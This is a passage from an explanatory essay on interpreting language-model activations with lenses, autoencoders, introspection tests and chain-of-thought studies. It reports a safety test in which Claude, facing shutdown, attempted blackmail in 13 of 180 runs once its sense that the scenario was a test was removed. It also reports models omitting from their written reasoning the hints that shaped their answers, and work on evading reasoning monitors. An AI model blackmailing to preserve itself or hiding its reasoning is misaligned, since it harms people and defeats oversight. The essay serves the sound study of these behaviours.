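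The lens also misses content that the model is clearly using. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. The model must also have tracked the language in some other form that the swap didn't affect.

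Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 of these words are active at once in the middle layers. Together, the words account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Much of the rest seems to handle things like grammar, but some of it, like the other record of the Spanish passage, has content that the lens doesn't show. The lens also can't directly name a concept for which the model has no single token.

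The researchers compare these words to the contents of a "global workspace", which some neuroscientists think makes information available to many parts of the brain at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Reading what a state is about doesn't require settling whether the system is conscious.

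A list of words also leaves out how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to the thought that spiders have eight legs or to the thought that they don't. It can be even harder to tell what attitude a model takes toward a thought, such as whether it intends something or is only considering it. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a company's emails and found that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before Claude had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Claude didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, though someone reading those words might have concluded that it was planning a crime.

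The lens also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". In 71% of the runs, Claude wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the parts of the activations for words of this kind, that share fell to 3%, and Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. "Fake" therefore seems to have been part of a judgement that the situation wasn't real, and that judgement affected what Claude did. The researchers didn't do a similar test for "murder", so it is unclear whether that word was part of a plan, a fear or a description of the plot.

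Most of the evidence about the lens comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, though *J-Space* (2026) reproduces a small example on an open model.

Other tools describe an activation in full sentences, so they could in principle report a proposition and an attitude to it. Some insert the activation into a new prompt and have the model describe it. Others train a second model to answer questions about activations. A third kind trains one network to write a description and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Gurnee and colleagues warn that these tools take more computation to use and can add details that aren't in the activation. A successful rebuild is some protection against added details, but the two networks might develop a private code in which the sentences don't mean what they seem to.

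| Method | What it recovers | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | one proposition, held like a belief | they know the true state of the game or story |
| Sparse autoencoder | mostly concepts | they look at what activates a unit, then turn it up |
| Jacobian lens | single words, mostly for concepts | they use questions with a known hidden step, then swap the words |
| Description in sentences | possibly propositions and attitudes | in one version, they rebuild the activation from the description |

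### Whether a model can report on itself

A language model would be much easier to read if it could report what its own states were about. Researchers can test whether it has any special knowledge of itself by comparing it with another model trained on its behaviour.

In "Looking Inward: Language Models Can Learn About Themselves by Introspection" (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict its own answers better than another model can. They trained a model to predict facts about its answers, such as the second letter, without first giving the answer. They trained a different model to predict the same facts about the first one. In one comparison, the first model's predictions were correct nearly half the time, and those of the second, which was more capable overall, were correct about a third of the time. The first model's advantage disappeared on harder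 tasks, such as predicting something about a long story it would write.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such advantage in "Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" (2025). They asked models about grammar and word probabilities, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models actually assigned to sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

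Even a clear advantage wouldn't show that a model can read its own states. It might predict its answer without interpreting those states, by running part of the calculation that would produce the answer, just as a robot could predict its twin by running the program they share.

A more direct test is to add a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects anything. Jack Lindsey did this in "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (2025). The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials with the most effective settings, and it almost never reported one when none had been added. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model that always reported detecting something would also do so in every trial where a concept had been added.

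In a similar test by Gurnee and colleagues, a model reported the added concept in 54% of trials. When they disabled a small group of components that pass these words from one point in the text to another, the rate fell to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components didn't lower it.

One objection is that the added pattern by definition makes the model more likely to say the word, so it isn't surprising that the model said it. But when the researchers added the pattern for "lightning" to the user's question, the model used the word only when it had to name what it had noticed. That looks more like a report than a slip of the tongue, though a strong, artificial signal may be much easier to detect than an ordinary thought.

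The researchers also split the activation pattern for a concept into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part made up only about 6 or 7% of the pattern's variation. Swapping that part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest. A model's reports about itself therefore seem to draw on a small part of its state, much as McDermott's robot could report that something looked red but not how it had worked that out.

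Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, often in complete sentences that mention goals and probabilities. If this writing were accurate and complete, it would be close to a log of the model's thoughts. Chalmers cites work from 2023 in which models gave false reasons for their answers. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues found the same problem in newer models. They slipped hints into questions and, when a hint changed the answer, checked whether the model mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

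Written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to do the task. In "When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors" (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues found that models had trouble hiding their reasoning on problems they couldn't solve without writing it down. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found that when they removed the most active unspoken words, Claude's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out the steps, which put some of the work in readable text.

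### How much anyone has read

Researchers with full access to a language model can identify any of its states exactly. They can also predict what it will do by running it, apart from small rounding differences and any random choice of words. Interpreting those states remains difficult.

Researchers are much worse at identifying brain states and predicting what follows from them. Scans are coarse, and electrodes record from only a tiny part of the brain, so many different brain states would give the same measurements. Tang's decoder could partly predict how a brain would respond to a story, but that is far from predicting what the person would do next.

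| System | Identify | Predict | Interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, from scans | only roughly | partly, for responses to known material | the gist of what a cooperative person hears, watches or recalls |
| Brain, from electrodes | in detail, but only for small areas | not tested here beyond decoding words | many silently spoken words, and whether the person is trying to speak |
| Language model | exactly | exactly, apart from chance and rounding | some concepts, fewer propositions and very few attitudes |

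Nobody has measured what share of a system's states researchers can interpret. The percentages in these studies are shares of test items, such as half of Horikawa's videos or 70% of Gurnee and colleagues' questions. The researchers chose those items because they knew the right answers. The lens can produce a list for any activation, but the lists are mostly meaningless in the first third of the network, and researchers sometimes can't interpret the lists from later layers.

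The experiments don't test whether an observer can grasp content new to her, because researchers chose videos, words and board positions that they could already think about. The Jacobian lens is similarly limited because it can list only words in the model's vocabulary. An autoencoder might find a feature for a concept that no human has, but that feature would probably be among the half or more of the units that nobody could interpret.
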